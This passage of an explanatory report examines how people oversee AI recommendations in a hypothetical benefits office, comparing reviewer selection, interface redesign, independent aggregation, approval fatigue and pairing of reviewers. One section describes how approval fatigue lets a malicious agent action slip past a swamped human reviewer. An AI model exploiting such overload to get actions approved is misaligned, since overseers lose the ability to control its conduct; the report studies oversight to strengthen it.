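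The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen argues that treating someone as an individual means using all relevant information that is reasonably available, which can include statistics. On this view, the questionnaire wrongs a candidate only if the office could easily have obtained better information about her. The objection still has some force because the office could test her on real files, but it would be much weaker if the office had only an hour and no suitable files.

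Another philosopher, Benjamin Eidelson, connects treating people as individuals with respecting their autonomy. He argues that we should give weight to how people have shaped their lives through their choices. This helps explain why a genetic test seems worse than a test of benefit rules, even if both predict equally well. A candidate can study the rules and try again, but she can do nothing about her genes and little about her working memory.

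The harm also grows if many employers use the same test. If one benefits office wrongly rejects a candidate, she can normally apply to another. But if they all use the same questionnaire, they will all make the same false prediction about her.

### What about the people whom missed errors harm?

Families also have a stake in who reviews their cases. If the office fails to catch a wrong refusal, a family may lose its home, while a rejected candidate loses one post and can usually look for another. Screening also doesn't change the number of reviewing posts. In the earlier example, reviewers chosen by questionnaire would catch 160 more of the AI's errors a year than reviewers chosen by lottery. It seems hard to justify the lottery to those 160 families on the grounds that it spared some candidates a questionnaire.

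This is a strong argument for choosing reviewers carefully, but a weaker one for choosing them by traits. On the earlier estimates, reviewers chosen by a test with twenty seeded errors would catch roughly 250 to 450 more errors a year than reviewers chosen by lottery, so an office that cites the families' interests should be willing to pay for the better test. The families might also prefer that the office spend the money on a better AI system or more time per file, neither of which requires turning anyone away.

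The families' interests can also conflict. If the chosen reviewers are only more cautious, they will overrule some correct decisions to pay, and the office would then be protecting some families while harming others.

### Would selecting sceptics skew the decisions?

Screening reviewers by their attitude to AI could affect more than accuracy, because people who distrust AI may also differ from enthusiasts in their views on government, technology or how generous benefits should be. These differences matter little when the rules fix the amount of a benefit, but an official's values are part of the decision when she has to judge whether a broken boiler is an "exceptional hardship".

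Suppose scepticism about AI correlates at 0.15 with catching errors and at 0.3 with generosity towards claimants. The second figure is invented, but it isn't unusually high for two related attitudes. Choosing the more sceptical half of candidates would raise the group's average error-catching by 0.12 standard deviations and its average generosity by 0.24, according to the formula for the gain from selection. Generosity would rise twice as much as error-catching, which would in effect change the office's benefits policy without a vote.

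American courts have dealt with a similar problem in death penalty cases. Prosecutors may exclude jurors whose opposition to the death penalty would prevent them from following the law, but research suggested that the remaining jurors are more willing to convict. In *Lockhart v. McCree* (1986), the Supreme Court assumed this was true and still allowed the practice. Critics of the practice object that screening jurors for the sentencing decision also affects the verdict.

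An existing group of reviewers isn't neutral either. If managers ask for volunteers, people who like AI may come forward first, and adding a few sceptics could make the group more balanced. The office can check whether the new group decides differently by giving the old and new groups the same discretionary cases and comparing how often they grant extra money. An attitude screen would still be hard to defend in public, because the office would be choosing officials by their opinions for a benefit that is probably small.

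### Who gets the blame when a "resistant" reviewer misses an error?

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for the position of a person who is blamed for a failure she had little power to prevent. The human operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish's examples include the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. Public accounts of both stressed operators' mistakes, even though confusing instruments or automation had contributed.

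A selection test could make this worse. An official who has passed a test of resistance to automation bias will seem careless when she misses an error, because the test supposedly showed that she could catch it. Yet reviewers who pass still miss many errors. In the earlier example, each of the twenty reviewers sees about 250 wrong recommendations a year. The group chosen by questionnaire catches 53% of them, so an average reviewer in that group misses nearly 120.

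Reviewers may deserve some blame. An official who approves files without opening them has done something wrong, and never holding reviewers responsible would remove one reason for them to check. The office can distinguish such cases from ordinary misses by looking at whether the official opened the file, how much time she had and how often her colleagues miss the same kind of error.

Test results can also protect the reviewer if the office records them honestly. A record that she caught eleven of twenty seeded errors shows that her managers knew, when they gave her the job, that she would miss many real ones. They would then have to explain why they relied on her as the only safeguard. Certifying her as "resistant to automation bias" instead would make it easier to blame her for every miss.

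## Does changing the review process do more than changing the reviewers?

If officials at the benefits office miss half of the AI's errors, the office can look for better officials or change how its officials work. Changing how they work should help more. Even the very experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment got fewer than half of the cases right when the AI's suggestion was wrong, and trait tests barely identify the people who do better. The screen, the workload and the order in which information appears affect every reviewer.

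In the earlier example, selecting officials with a questionnaire that had a correlation of 0.2 raised the share of errors caught from 50% to about 53%. A new review screen that added four percentage points would do more, and the office would not have to turn anyone away. The screen would also help an office that needs all forty of its officials and so gains nothing from selection.

But the conclusion also assumes that someone knows which changes help. A change that affects every reviewer can make them all perform worse. When Beck and colleagues made workers type in a correction, the workers accepted more wrong values. The point about traits is also narrower than it sounds, because tests with seeded errors probably predict performance better than questionnaires do.

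### What a reviewer needs besides ability

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examines 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms. He concludes that people mostly can't provide the oversight required, so the policies make flawed systems look safe and let vendors and agencies avoid responsibility for the harm those systems cause.

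Green would rely on institutions instead. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that its planned form of human review works. The public would then review this case, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with democratic approval. Under such a rule, the benefits office would have to show results, for example from tests with seeded errors, whether it had hired resistant officials or redesigned the screen. Green's argument is about people in general, so it allows for exceptions, such as the estimated 10% of bail judges who did better than the algorithm.

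Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set out four things a reviewer needs to reduce an AI system's risks. She must be able to change the outcome, know enough about the case and the system, be in control of her actions, and want to do the job properly. An official who can't edit the amount the AI proposes lacks the power to change the outcome. One who never receives a family's letter about their case lacks knowledge, and one at the end of a ten-hour shift may lack self-control. An official who earns a bonus for clearing files quickly may not want to look for errors.

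Sterz and colleagues also list sixteen factors that help or hinder reviewers. Ten concern the system's design or the reviewer's surroundings, such as time pressure and conflicting roles. The other six concern the reviewer, but an employer can influence several of these through training, rest and motivation. Domain expertise and conscientiousness are the clearest qualities to select for. The researchers expect conscientious people to stay attentive and well informed, but they infer this from what the trait means, not from data on AI review.

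Two of their examples show the limits of changing the review process and of changing the reviewers. A racist who oversees university admissions could overrule the system whenever it ranks applicants of colour highly, and a better interface wouldn't stop him from wanting to. Watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles could be so dull that no normal person can keep paying attention, and an employer would then have little hope of finding someone who can.

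*Keeping an Eye on AI*, the 2026 oversight framework, also considers the individual reviewer. Its conditions for stepping in include her skills, willingness to act and understanding of the situation, as well as her authority and whether the step is feasible. Its main addition is to spread oversight over several layers. In a hospital, a radiologist corrects single reports, a clinical safety officer looks for patterns across many reports, and a compliance officer can demand that the developer retrain the system. When the researchers applied the framework to hiring, they found a risk that two designated overseers would each leave the responsibility to the other, so adding people doesn't automatically make a process safer.

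A commentary on medical AI, described in Duke Health's *Comment*, gives a shorter list: knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them and a practical way to intervene. An employer can hire for knowledge or teach it, but reviewers can't bring time or authority to the job.

### Two experiments with doctors

All of these conditions are plausible, but only experiments can show how much a particular change helps. In an encouraging 2026 trial by Qazi and colleagues, 72 physicians made diagnoses with advice from a language model. Showing cues about the advice's accuracy beside it raised their scores by 7.6 percentage points, with an interval from 1.4 to 13.9. In the earlier trial with AI-trained doctors in Pakistan, flawed advice had lowered scores by 14 points, so a gain of 7.6 would make up for about half of that loss. However, the interval is so wide that the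 true benefit could be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly enough to cancel the loss.

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested a form of cognitive forcing in which reviewers record their own answer before they see the AI's. The 48 participants, 18 of them final-year medical students, each classified 40 heartbeat recordings as normal or abnormal. Half had to answer before they saw the AI's recommendation and could then revise their answer. The others saw the recommendation first.

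The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in its developers' tests, but didn't tell them it would get worse. It was right about nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. During the last ten, the picture of the sound on the screen also came from a different recording, which gave participants another sign that something was wrong.

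Average accuracy with the AI fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Answering first didn't help overall. In the last block, people who answered first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for the others. This difference is a little under two standard errors, which is weak evidence that answering first does harm, but it makes a benefit of more than about two points in that block unlikely.

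Surprisingly, people gave up answers they had already written down. Their unaided answers stayed about as accurate, but they became less confident in them, and their confidence fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised 96% may have led doctors to doubt themselves instead of the system. Such accuracy cues can help only while they are accurate. If a benefits office displays an old accuracy figure after the benefit rules have changed, its officials may keep deferring to the system when they should stop.

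Only six of the 48 participants mentioned the decline without prompting, and only 18 reported it when the researchers asked about changes in the system. Reviewers are in a poor position to notice such a decline, because each sees only a few cases. Suppose the office's twenty officials handle 2,000 recommendations a week, of which 5% are wrong, and catch half of the errors. Each official then corrects 2.5 errors in an average week. If the AI's error rate doubles, she corrects five, but she would correct five or more in about one normal week in nine anyway. Across the whole office, corrections rise from 50 a week to 100, while chance usually moves the total by only about seven. A manager who tracks the total would notice within a week what no single official could be sure of. (This ignores corrections that officials make by mistake.)

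The study doesn't support choosing reviewers by experience, because accounting for work experience or self-rated skill didn't change its conclusions. But participants' scores in the last block had a standard deviation of 25 points, and luck over ten recordings explains less than half of that variance. The true standard deviation was probably about 20 points. Since the AI was always wrong in that block, some of this spread may only reflect how cautious participants were.

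### What should reviewers see?

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied how different displays affect people who check facts (*Human-AI Complementarity*, 2025). Online workers judged whether sentences written by Gemini, Google's AI model, were accurate. An AI fact-checker researched the same sentences and was correct on 87.7% of them, while a majority vote of the workers was correct on 80.6%.

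The researchers first divided the work by accepting the AI's verdict when it was confident and using the workers' majority vote for the other 280 of the 1,918 sentences. This raised accuracy to 89.3%, because the workers judged 71% of those 280 sentences correctly, compared with 61% for the AI.

Workers then saw different parts of the AI's research on these hard sentences. When the AI was wrong, workers who saw its verdict with either its reasoning or its confidence were less accurate than those without help. The verdict with reasoning was also the most helpful display when the AI was right, so its benefit and harm roughly cancelled out. The best display showed only search results and quotations from the sources. It raised accuracy from 71% to 79% when the AI was right and made no significant difference when it was wrong. With this display and majority voting, the combined process judged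 91.3% of all the sentences correctly.

For the benefits office, this would mean showing an official the payslip and the income rule before the proposed amount. It is less clear why confidence scores misled people here while accuracy cues helped the physicians in the trial by Qazi and colleagues. One possible reason is that the workers saw only sentences on which the AI was unsure, so its scores did little to separate good advice from bad.

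The best display's benefit of about four percentage points also disappeared in a later round, when the workers had more practice. Workers without help had improved from 75% to 83% accuracy, a larger gain than the best display had produced. The search results and quotations no longer helped, and a display with the AI's verdict, reasoning and confidence made workers less accurate. Practice is the most likely cause of that improvement between rounds, although weaker workers may also have left the pool. An office would therefore have to test its display again as its staff improve.

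Dividing work by the AI's confidence may not help much on other tasks either. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried it on questions that ranged from expert knowledge to spotting deception. This raised accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.3%. People were right and the AI wrong on just 8.9% of the questions, and the AI was often as confident about those as about the rest.

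On the questions where the AI was least confident, showing people its two most likely answers raised their accuracy from 28% to 38%. Accuracy rose 17 percentage points when the AI's answer was right and 5 points when it was wrong, and the 5-point gain wasn't statistically significant. So a display can make reviewers more accurate without helping them much to catch the AI's errors.

### Do warnings and reminders help?

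The easiest change is to tell reviewers to be careful. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) asked 93 people, mostly students, to choose five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. A system rated the applicants on screen, but it overrated two unsuitable people for each job and underrated a suitable one. A third of the participants read a warning that such systems make errors, another third read that they were legally responsible for the decision and would have to explain it afterwards, and the rest received only basic instructions.

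The warning made people check more. For the first job, those who received it opened an average of 15 detailed pages, compared with 8 in the group with basic instructions. They also rated their own decisions more highly, but didn't choose significantly more of the right applicants. The reminder about responsibility had no significant effect on checking or choices.

Warnings may still be useful despite these results. People who opened more detailed pages for the first job also chose better (correlation 0.49). If checking caused the better choices, the extra checking would have added about 0.25 correct applicants per person, too few for a study of this size to detect reliably. The observed gain was 0.29 for the first job, but the warned group did slightly worse on the second. The task was also easy. Every group averaged above four out of five, so there was little room to improve.

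The rise in self-ratings is a reason for caution. If a warning makes officials feel they have checked well but doesn't improve their decisions, managers who rely on what their staff tell them will think the problem is solved.

### Keeping human and AI judgments apart

A more thorough redesign stops the AI from influencing the reviewer at all. In independent aggregation, a person and an AI judge each case separately, and a rule settles their disagreements. Berger and colleagues studied a version in which a second person, who hasn't seen the AI's answer either, breaks the tie. If human and AI errors are independent and both people are right with probability pH, the share of correct decisions is:

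P = pH·pA + pH²(1 − pA) + (1 − pH)·pA·pH

This is the earlier formula for a reviewer with AI advice, with HR replaced by pH and FAR by 1 − pH. The second person sides with the AI's right answers as often as she gets cases right herself, and with its wrong answers as often as she gets cases wrong. So the office now needs people who can calculate a family's aid instead of people who can judge AI advice.

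The table compares three ways of settling disagreements when people working alone are right 70% of the time. The middle row uses the average rates that Berger and colleagues found.

| Who settles disagreements | HR | FAR | Accuracy with a 90% AI | Accuracy with a 60% AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A reviewer with fairly good discrimination | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.895 | 0.760 |
| A typical reviewer in the data | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.778 | 0.705 |
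| A second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.868 | 0.742 |

The second person does much better than the typical reviewer but slightly worse than someone who is good at judging advice. With the 90% system, a reviewer who accepted all of its advice would still do better than all three.

The real results are consistent with this. Independent aggregation was more accurate than AI advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 points, with a pooled gain of 4.45 points (interval 3.73 to 5.27). Berger and colleagues also compared it with AI advice that came with an explanation, under sixteen conditions. Independent aggregation did better in eleven, about equally well in two and worse in three. All three worse results came from a task of spotting fake hotel reviews. People alone were right only 51% of the time on that task, so the second person did little better than chance.

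Independent aggregation lets more of the AI's errors through, which is a serious drawback for anyone worried about automation bias. When the AI was wrong, the procedure was about 12 points less accurate than people with AI advice. The second person rejected the AI's wrong answer only 47% of the time, compared with 80% for people who received advice after answering correctly on their own. The procedure was still more accurate overall because the AI was right 77% of the time, and in those cases the procedure was about 10 points more accurate.

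On these figures, that trade has no advantage once accepting a wrong answer is about three times as harmful as overruling a right one. This could easily be the case in an office whose AI wrongly stops families' payments.

The procedure also takes more staff time. People and the AI disagreed in about a third of cases on average, so an office with 100,000 cases a year would need about 33,000 second readings. Berger and colleagues didn't compare this with giving a single reviewer a third more time. They also simulated the procedure by pairing existing answers from other experiments, so they didn't see how staff behave when they know that a colleague will settle any dispute. Their tasks had two possible answers, but a benefits office deals with amounts and would have to decide how far apart two amounts can be before they count as a disagreement.

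### Workload and approval fatigue

A reviewer who starts out careful may not stay careful. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". They discuss AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps and often ask a person for permission along the way. After approving many harmless steps, people stop reading what they approve, which is known as approval fatigue. Using AI for a long time may also erode the skills people need to check it.

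If Mitchell and colleagues are right, the result of a selection test is valid only for a limited time. An official chosen for her skill in January may have lost some of it by December because the AI has been doing the calculations for her. They therefore recommend breaks, rotation between tasks and regular practice without AI. They also recommend that software check whatever needs no judgment, so that people can concentrate on the rest. Their paper argues from earlier research and doesn't test these measures together.

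Asking for more approvals can make review less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a reviewer who receives five requests with one who receives hundreds and approves a malicious action buried among them. Suppose an official reviews 100 files a week, five of the files contain an error, and she catches half of the errors because she has to hurry. If software instead picks out the 30 riskiest files and she has time to catch 80% of the errors in those, she does better if they include at least four of the five errors. With four, she catches an average of 3.2 errors instead of 2.5. With only two, she catches 1.6, and nobody reviews the files containing the other three.

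Mitchell and colleagues also recommend planting errors in the AI's output, but to support reviewers rather than select them. When a reviewer misses a planted error, the employer can give her a break, a different task or more training. This makes sense if she missed it because she was tired that day. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that managers could use the results to rate staff, as a selection scheme would. An office that uses planted errors for both purposes should tell its officials so, and should expect them to look harder for planted errors than for real ones.

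Besides design changes, they want reviewers to have the expertise to evaluate the AI's output and nothing to gain from approving it.

### Comparing the gains

The effects of redesign and selection are hard to compare in percentage points because the points can measure different things. The questionnaire's 3.2-point gain is in the share of the AI's errors caught, so it isn't directly comparable to the 4.45-point gain in overall accuracy from independent aggregation. If 5% of the AI's recommendations are wrong, the questionnaire's gain raises overall accuracy by at most 0.16 points.

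Measuring the improvement in standard deviations is fairer. If half of the 72 physicians saw the cues and the analysis simply compared two groups, Qazi and colleagues' interval implies a standard deviation of about 13 points. The gain of 7.6 points is then nearly 0.6 standard deviations. The table compares this with other results on the same measure.

| Change | Gain in standard deviations |
|---|---|
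| Accuracy cues beside the advice (Qazi and colleagues) | 0.6 (interval 0.1 to 1.0) |
| Warning about errors, first job (Kupfer and colleagues) | 0.4, not significant |
| Warning about errors, second job (Kupfer and colleagues) | −0.1, not significant |
| Answering first, when the AI was always wrong (Schlicker and colleagues) | −0.5, not significant on its own |
| Choosing the top half on a trait test with a correlation of 0.2 | 0.16 |
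| Choosing the top half on a test with twenty seeded errors | 0.3 to 0.5 |

An office that chooses the top half of candidates would need a test with a correlation of about 0.7 to match the accuracy cues, far higher than any trait test reaches. If it could choose only the top tenth, about 0.33 would be enough. But the estimate of the cues' effect comes from one fairly small trial and may be too high. If the true effect is at the lower end of the interval, a trait test with a correlation of 0.13 would match it.

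The table doesn't support a general claim that redesign beats selection. The best redesign improved results more than a trait test probably would, but another may have made them worse. A test with seeded errors falls in between, though its range is only an estimate based on bail judges and other jobs. The results from Google DeepMind and from independent aggregation can't be included in the table because they combine many people's answers or many different tasks, which leaves no single spread between people to divide by. None of these studies compared a redesigned process with a selected group of reviewers doing the same work.

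A change to the review process is also easier to reverse than a decision to reject a candidate. An office can try a new screen on half of its files for a month, measure the result with seeded errors, and go back to the old screen if the new one doesn't work.

### Using both

An office can both redesign its review process and select its reviewers. In independent aggregation, the result depends heavily on who breaks the ties. Berger and colleagues sorted people into low, middle and high performers by their accuracy without AI. For a middle performer, the procedure was 9.7 points more accurate than AI advice when a high performer broke the ties, and 3.3 points less accurate when a low performer did. This 13-point range is larger than the average gain from the procedure. Chance inflates the range somewhat, because the researchers ranked people by the same answers they then used to simulate the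 ties.

If a third of cases need a second reading, about a quarter of all readings are tie-breaks. The benefits office could give these to the best five of its twenty officials and keep the other fifteen as first readers. This is more selective than picking the top half, and nobody loses their job.

Judging by the same data, a redesign can make selection less valuable. Independent aggregation added 8 points over AI advice for low performers but only 1.9 for high performers, so it mattered less who read a case first. Other changes may favour different people, and it is still unclear who benefits from cognitive forcing. An office that plans to both redesign its process and select reviewers should redesign first and then test its officials on the new process, because a ranking from the old one may no longer hold.

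## Can reviewers be matched to cases and to each other instead of screened out?

A benefits office that needs all its officials as reviewers gains nothing from screening them, but it can still use the differences between them. It can give them different review interfaces, send each file to the official most likely to catch an error in it, or pair officials who miss different errors. These methods work best when officials have different weaknesses.

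### Does the best review screen depend on the person?

In an aptitude–treatment interaction, the best procedure (the "treatment") depends on a characteristic of the person (the "aptitude"). The psychologist Lee Cronbach argued in 1957 that researchers should study people and procedures together, because the teaching method that is best on average may be wrong for some pupils. By 1975 he was more cautious, because later studies had failed to replicate many interactions.

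An interaction doesn't always justify treating people differently. In the simplest case, the effect of a new screen on an official's catch rate is:

effect = b + k·A

Here A is the official's distance from the average on some trait, in standard deviations, b is the effect on an average official, and k is how much the effect changes with each standard deviation. If a new screen adds 10 points for experienced officials and 5 for new officials, everyone should get it. Matching helps only if the effect is positive for some officials and negative for others. For example, the new screen might raise experienced officials from 60% to 70% and lower new officials from 50% to 40%. If the two groups are equally large, the average is 55% when everyone uses the same screen, whichever it is, and 60% when each group uses the screen it does better with.

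*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) looked for such an interaction with need for cognition. Its 199 online participants saw photos of meals and were asked to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested replacements, but in a quarter of the meals it overlooked that ingredient. Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others saw the suggestion only after giving their own answer, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button, which are all forms of cognitive forcing.

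When the AI was wrong, 8% of answers named the right ingredient if the suggestion appeared immediately, 27% with cognitive forcing, and 49% with no AI. Cognitive forcing therefore recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to the wrong advice. Across all meals, however, it made no significant difference (57% against 56%), which implies that people did slightly worse with it when the AI was right.

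The researchers then split the participants at the median score for need for cognition. These are the results for meals where the AI was wrong:

| Need for cognition | Right ingredient, immediate advice | Right ingredient, cognitive forcing | Followed the AI, immediate advice | Followed the AI, cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 8% | 29% | 77% | 57% |
| Low | 9% | 26% | 50% | 37% |

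Buçinca and colleagues conclude that cognitive forcing helped the high group more. On a stricter measure, which also required the best replacement, the high group improved from 2% to 11% and the low group from 3% to 6%, and only the high group's improvement was statistically significant. But they tested each group separately and did not test whether one gained more than the other. Judging by their standard errors, the difference between the gains is about 1.5 standard errors on the stricter measure and half a standard error on the simpler one, so it could easily be chance.

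Even if the difference is real, it gives an office no reason to match people to screens. On the simpler measure, the high group gained 21 points and the low group gained 17. In the formula, the effect would reach zero only for someone more than seven standard deviations below average, and no such person exists.

The table also shows that people with a high need for cognition, who enjoy thinking, followed the AI's wrong suggestions more often than people with a low need for it. Anyone screening for this trait would expect the opposite. The low group was still no more accurate on the meals where the AI was wrong, because it more often chose some other wrong ingredient, and it was much less accurate overall.

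### Have these interactions been replicated?

Later results are mixed. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, had 288 people decide on loan applications with different kinds of AI explanation. People with high and low need for cognition didn't differ significantly in accuracy or mental effort. The experiment tested explanations rather than cognitive forcing, so it isn't a direct replication. Cau and Spano also describe an earlier study of music recommendations, in which explanations made people with a low need for cognition more confident and people with a high need less confident. The group that ran that study found no such effect in a follow-up, possibly because the follow-up always showed the explanations instead of showing them on request.

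If cognitive forcing really helps one group 4 points more than the other, a direct replication would need roughly thirty times as many participants as the original to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) used a learning algorithm to match AI support to people and situations. They recorded how 142 people chose exercise plans for fictional clients with four kinds of support: none, an explanation only, a recommendation with an explanation, or a recommendation on request. From these records, the algorithm learned which support led to the most correct answers in each situation, separately for people with high and low need for cognition. In tests with 316 and 964 new people, the resulting rules led to higher accuracy than always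 showing the recommendation.

The kinds of support that were best for accuracy did not differ significantly between the two groups (p = 0.10), although Harvard SEAS, the university's engineering school, presents the work as AI that adjusts to each user. For both groups, the algorithm mostly showed the recommendation when it was right and withheld it when it was wrong. It could do this because the researchers had given it data on which recommendations were wrong, and an office with that information would have little need for reviewers.

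The best evidence of an interaction concerns confidence. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), 455 people made financial decisions with an AI that either always gave advice or sometimes withheld it. Among people who considered themselves experts, withholding some advice raised acceptance of later advice from 38% to 53%. Among the others, acceptance fell from 73% to 68%. The difference between the two effects was statistically significant, although the fall on its own was not. Withholding some advice may therefore help an office whose confident officials ignore a good system. But all the advice in the experiment was good, so the results can't show who would catch a bad system's errors.

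### How much must the office know about each person?

An office can also tailor its screens to how officials behave, without asking about their traits. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, found that people who accepted many wrong answers from the AI in the first half of a session also did so in the second half. Personality traits were only marginally related to this tendency.

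A follow-up, *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2025), used seeded errors to sort people quickly. Participants had twenty minutes to solve logic puzzles about treating sick aliens. After two seeded errors, about six minutes in, the researchers could tell with 92% accuracy whether someone was in the more or the less reliant half.

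An office shouldn't expect to sort its officials so easily. The 92% applies to one session on one task, where some people checked the AI's answers and others accepted them without checking. If officials' true catch rates average 50% with a standard deviation of 20 points, as in the earlier examples, two seeded errors would put only about two-thirds of them in the correct half, and it would take around 80 seeded errors to reach 92%.

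The researchers then tried tailored advice on 526 people. They hid the AI's wrong answers from the more reliant half, whose accuracy rose to 3 points above the AI's own, compared with 3 points below for those who always saw its answer first. The less reliant half gained nothing, and overall accuracy did not improve significantly. As in the exercise study, the tailoring depended on knowing when the AI was wrong.

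Tailoring may even have led some careful people to rely too much on the AI. In the less reliant half, people with tailored advice followed 41% of the AI's wrong answers, while those who saw a random mix of advice and no advice followed 18%. Swaroop and colleagues think the tailored group had too little time with the mix to learn to check the AI's answers.

Traits were again a poor substitute for observing people. In the first experiment, the more reliant half scored lower on need for cognition and openness. In the second, neither difference was significant, but the more reliant half was more agreeable, less neurotic and less inclined to actively open-minded thinking. The last result also conflicts with the writing experiment described earlier, in which open-minded people were worse at finding errors.

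Learning which screen suits an individual takes more data than learning whether she is reliant. With 50 seeded errors on each of two screens, the difference between her catch rates has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* (Bhatt, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents Modiste, a tool that tries different kinds of support on each person and gradually favours those that work, so fewer trials are wasted on those that don't. Modiste requires feedback on whether each answer was right, which an office often can't get quickly.

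Some systems respond to a person's current state instead. The assistant in *Adjust for Trust* (2025) gave arguments for its answer when the user's trust was low and arguments against it when trust was high. This reduced inappropriate reliance and improved accuracy by up to 20%. Such a system doesn't depend on lasting differences between officials, so it is closer to redesigning the process than to matching people.

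### Sending each file to the right reviewer

Matching people to files is more promising, because someone who knows the rules for self-employed income could plausibly catch errors that a disability specialist misses. Computer scientists have a method for this called learning to defer. In its basic form, a system decides some cases itself and passes the others to a person. When several experts are available, some versions of the system also choose which one gets each case. In the benefits office, an official would still review every file, so the system would only have to choose the official.

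The office would first distribute files at random, some with deliberately planted errors, and record each file's type and whether the official caught the error. Random distribution matters because an official who receives only easy files will look better than she is. The system would then estimate each official's catch rate for each type of file. Estimates based on little data should stay close to the average, because a good record may just be luck. Finally, the system would send each new file to the officials with the best estimates for that type, but keep distributing a few at random to check whether catch rates have changed.

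The best official can't review everything, so the system also needs a limit on each person's workload. Here are two invented officials and their catch rates:

| Official | Self-employed applicants | Disability claims |
|---|---|---|
| Dora | 80% | 70% |
| Emil | 40% | 60% |

Dora is better than Emil at catching both kinds of error. If the two kinds are equally common and each official can take half the files, random distribution catches 62.5% of the errors. Giving Dora the self-employed applicants and Emil the disability claims catches 70%, while the opposite arrangement catches only 55%. Matching helps because Dora's lead is larger on the self-employed applicants. If she led by the same amount on both kinds of file, matching would add nothing.

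Giving Dora all the files would catch 75%, but only if she stayed as careful with twice the work. If the extra load lowered her catch rates by more than 5 points, the office would do better to split the files between her and Emil. Emil would also lose practice if Dora took every file, and the office would depend on one person who might fall ill or resign. Even if each official gets a fair number of files, the best officials may end up with all the difficult ones, which take longer and make their records look worse. The office should therefore count the expected working time as well as the files, and compare officials only on similar cases.

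The estimates need a lot of data. With five kinds of file and 20 seeded errors of each kind, every official has to review 100 seeded errors. If one file in ten contains a seeded error, that takes 1,000 files, or about twenty working days. Even then, if Dora's true lead over Emil were only 10 points larger on one kind of file than on the other, the office would match them the wrong way round about a third of the time.

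Many published tests of learning to defer use simulated experts, which may be programmed to know some categories perfectly and guess at others. Real officials' strengths are probably less distinct, so these tests may overstate the benefit of matching. The Google DeepMind fact-checking study used real people, but it divided the work by the AI's confidence rather than by each worker's strengths.

An office can also decide which files should come with AI advice. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) provides a method for doing this and reports a trial of AI advice in Dane County, Wisconsin. A judge deciding whether to require cash bail saw an algorithm's recommendation in a random selection of cases. With the recommendation, the judge agreed with the algorithm about 6 percentage points more often but was no more accurate. The method can also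 compare decision-makers, which an office would need to do before matching officials to files.

### Are two reviewers better than one?

If the office can't predict who will catch an error, it can have two officials review the same file. How much this helps depends on whether they miss the same errors. Let q be the share of errors that each official misses, and ρ the correlation between their misses. Then:

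share caught by at least one = 1 − q² − ρ·q(1 − q)

If two officials each catch 60% of the AI's errors and their misses are independent, both miss 16% of the errors and the pair catches 84%. If the correlation between their misses is 0.5, both miss 28% and the pair catches 72%. At a correlation of 1, they miss the same errors, so the second official adds nothing and the pair catches 60%.

Some correlation is unavoidable because some errors are harder to see. The workers in the study by Beck and colleagues caught most misspelled numbers and values from the wrong cell, but few errors that required knowing the reporting rules. If these three kinds of error were equally common, two typical workers would together catch 81% of the errors, even if neither influenced the other, instead of the 87% expected if their misses were independent. Seeing the same AI advice probably raises the correlation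 further, because a convincing wrong amount can mislead both officials.

A second official also adds wrongful rejections. If each official wrongly rejects 10% of correct recommendations and one objection is enough to reject, the pair wrongly rejects 19%, assuming these mistakes are independent. The office could require both to object, but if their misses are independent, the pair would then catch only 36% of the errors, fewer than one official would catch alone. It is better to have someone look again when the two disagree.

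Working together may not reduce automation bias. Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and their colleagues compared two-person crews with individuals in a flight simulator. Kupfer and colleagues, reviewing this work, report that both were equally subject to the bias. Participants who learned about automation bias and were encouraged to verify the system did better than those who were only prompted to verify it.

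A crew might do no better than one person for at least two reasons. Its members may miss the same things because they look at the same display, or each may check less because the other is there. The second effect can be large without anyone noticing. If two officials who would each catch 60% of errors alone check less until each catches 37%, the pair still catches about 60%, even when their misses are independent.

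The office can hide the AI's answer from one official to make the officials' misses less alike, as when human and AI judgments are made independently and then combined. It can also have each official record a decision before they talk, to stop them from relying on each other. The AI Act similarly requires two people to confirm a remote biometric match separately, but their misses won't be independent if both see the same misleading match.

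### Should the office pair sceptics with enthusiasts?

Pairing a sceptic with an enthusiast may not make their misses any less alike, because the two may differ only in how cautious they are. If both notice the same clues and the sceptic just needs less evidence to object, she will catch everything the enthusiast catches, so the enthusiast adds nothing to the pair's catch rate.

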